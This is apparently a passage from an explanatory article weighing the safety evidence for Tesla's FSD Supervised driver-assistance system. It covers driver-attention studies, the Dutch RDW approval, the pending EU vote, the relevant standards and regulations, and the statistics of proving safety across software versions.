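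A 2024 study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) followed 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Together they drove over 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded quickly, and over the month they learned to stop the warnings from escalating. A low number of escalated warnings is therefore weak evidence of attention, because drivers can respond to a warning without watching the road.

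Drivers may fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car ahead moved aside to reveal an obstacle, and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, although they had their eyes on the road and had been told that they were responsible. They had come to expect the car to avoid it. Eye-tracking cameras could not have prevented these failures. A test track with a soft obstacle may make people less cautious, so the figure does not transfer directly to traffic.

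A network can therefore improve while the combination of network and driver gets worse. In a hypothetical example, an early version makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its wary driver misses 2% of them, which gives one crash per 50,000 miles. A later version makes an error only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has learned to trust it and misses 25%, which gives one crash per 40,000 miles. Nobody knows whether this has happened with FSD, because Tesla publishes neither the rate of dangerous errors nor the share that drivers miss.

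*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter to the Dutch regulator from the campaign group the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites IIHS research that found no convincing evidence that driver assistance prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by automatic emergency braking and similar features. It also cites a finding by US accident investigators that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes.

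Tesla has relaxed its reminders to American drivers, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that it would soon effectively allow them to text while using FSD, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 US states. In Europe, by contrast, the car now warns inattentive drivers earlier, and they must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

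### The Dutch approval

European authorities must approve a system before anyone can use it. On 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved FSD for the Netherlands. RDW stressed that the car is not self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check their eyes and hands, and the system becomes temporarily unavailable if they remain inattentive.

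RDW published some of the evidence in June, after the Dutch parliament questioned the minister. Its staff had spent over 3,000 hours on more than 1,000 test runs, and it had used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe. It compared Tesla's test cars with the newest Teslas driving without FSD, so FSD gained no advantage from being compared with older cars. RDW says it also checked how Tesla collected the data, and it rejects the claim that Tesla misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

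This is better evidence than Tesla's public comparison, but 1.8 million km is a short distance for measuring the rate of serious crashes. By Tesla's benchmark, average American drivers would have about 1.6 major collisions in that distance, and a one in five chance of having none. Even a record with no major collisions could not have shown that the system was safer than the average driver.

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven another 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW does not define "relevant". If the phrase covers every serious collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one serious collision per 8 million km. The 24 million km is about a twentieth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires for deaths.

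RDW also changed the wording of its conclusion. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring, and in June it called the system "at least as safe as" them. Between the two statements, ETSC asked for evidence of a benefit and for details of how RDW had tested night driving and overreliance after weeks of use.

The approval's conditions have become stricter. RDW now requires monthly safety reports instead of annual ones. Drivers could originally set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. In November RDW approved a maximum of 10%, and the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. Tesla also renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

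By late November, eleven other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval. EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), the twelve countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of the population, and adding Germany and France would bring the total to only 62.4%.

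As of early December 2026 no vote had taken place, though ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes first. According to the Danish road authority, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, if the member states reject the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will end too.

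### What the rules leave to the manufacturer

The Dutch approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. ETSC says FSD appears to go beyond even the regulation's forthcoming amendments. European law lets a national authority provisionally exempt new technology from existing rules, so the other member states have a say.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself and the driver may stop watching. When the driver needs to take over, the car must normally keep control for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Systems under Regulation 171 are less capable but can require more of the driver, who may have to respond at once.

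Three voluntary documents describe how to build the safety argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by the sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to trained components in road vehicles. UL 4600, which the Bremen railway researchers also used, covers vehicles that operate without a human supervisor, so it does not strictly apply to FSD.

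| Document | What the manufacturer has to do | What it largely decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find hazardous scenarios, reduce their risk and search for unknown ones | How much remaining risk is acceptable, and when to stop searching |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for the network, control its data and argue that the remaining errors are tolerable | Which measures of error to use, and the thresholds |
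| UL 4600 | Write a safety case that addresses long lists of possible hazards, have it independently assessed and track performance in service | The target failure rate and the form of the argument |
| UN Regulation 171 | Keep the driver engaged, warn of limits, pass an authority's tests and report on safety in service | How the network works, and much of how to detect an inattentive driver |
| UN Regulation 157 | Drive within set conditions, hand over in time and stop safely if the driver doesn't respond | How to achieve this, and most of the evidence beyond the prescribed tests |

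The first three give an assessor a good basis for asking questions, but a manufacturer could follow them conscientiously and still choose a weak target. European regulators can reject that choice before release. In the United States, NHTSA would normally have to find a defect in cars already on the road before it could act.

### Fleet data or proof

Manufacturers with large fleets have a serious argument for doing without proof. The set of images that contain a pedestrian is as hard to define as the set of TaxiNet's runway images, but a fleet encounters real pedestrians in all kinds of light, as well as rare situations that test engineers would be unlikely to invent. Once the manufacturer knows about a fault, it can retrain the network and update every car within weeks. Tesla, for example, addressed the fault at the junction in Joppa after complaints revealed it.

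Distance also accumulates quickly. A million cars that each drove 100 miles a week with the system on would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in under three weeks. At the American death rate they used, that distance would lead to three deaths on average.

The main objection is that each update to the weights creates a new controller. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an update has made major collisions 20% more frequent. If each version has N collisions over the same distance, the difference stands out from chance at the usual 95% level when

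ln 1.2 > 1.96 · √(2/N),

which requires N to be about 230. At one collision per 5 million miles, that is over 1.1 billion miles for each version. The million cars would need almost three months, and even then would have only about an even chance of detecting the change. By that time Tesla would probably have released another version.

Manufacturers can argue that successive versions have much in common, so old evidence still has some value. They can also replay recorded situations through each new version, and use near misses and minor collisions, which are more frequent than serious crashes, to spot problems sooner. These are good development methods, but manufacturers still have to show how much of the evidence carries over, since further training can make a network worse overall, as it did with one version of TaxiNet.

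In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how it defines and measures "regressions", and for any comparisons between versions. Tesla's internal documents frequently use the term, which in software usually means things that a new version does worse than the old one.

RDW applies the same reasoning to whole regions, saying that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable because they use different software. If so, the billions of miles driven in America contribute little to the European safety case, and American crashes are not direct evidence against the European version.

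European authorities test each update before release. RDW called the November change to the speed setting minor and found no unintended consequences, which is plausible for a limit that an engineer can read in the code. A retrained network is much harder to assess, because retraining can alter the car's response to any situation.
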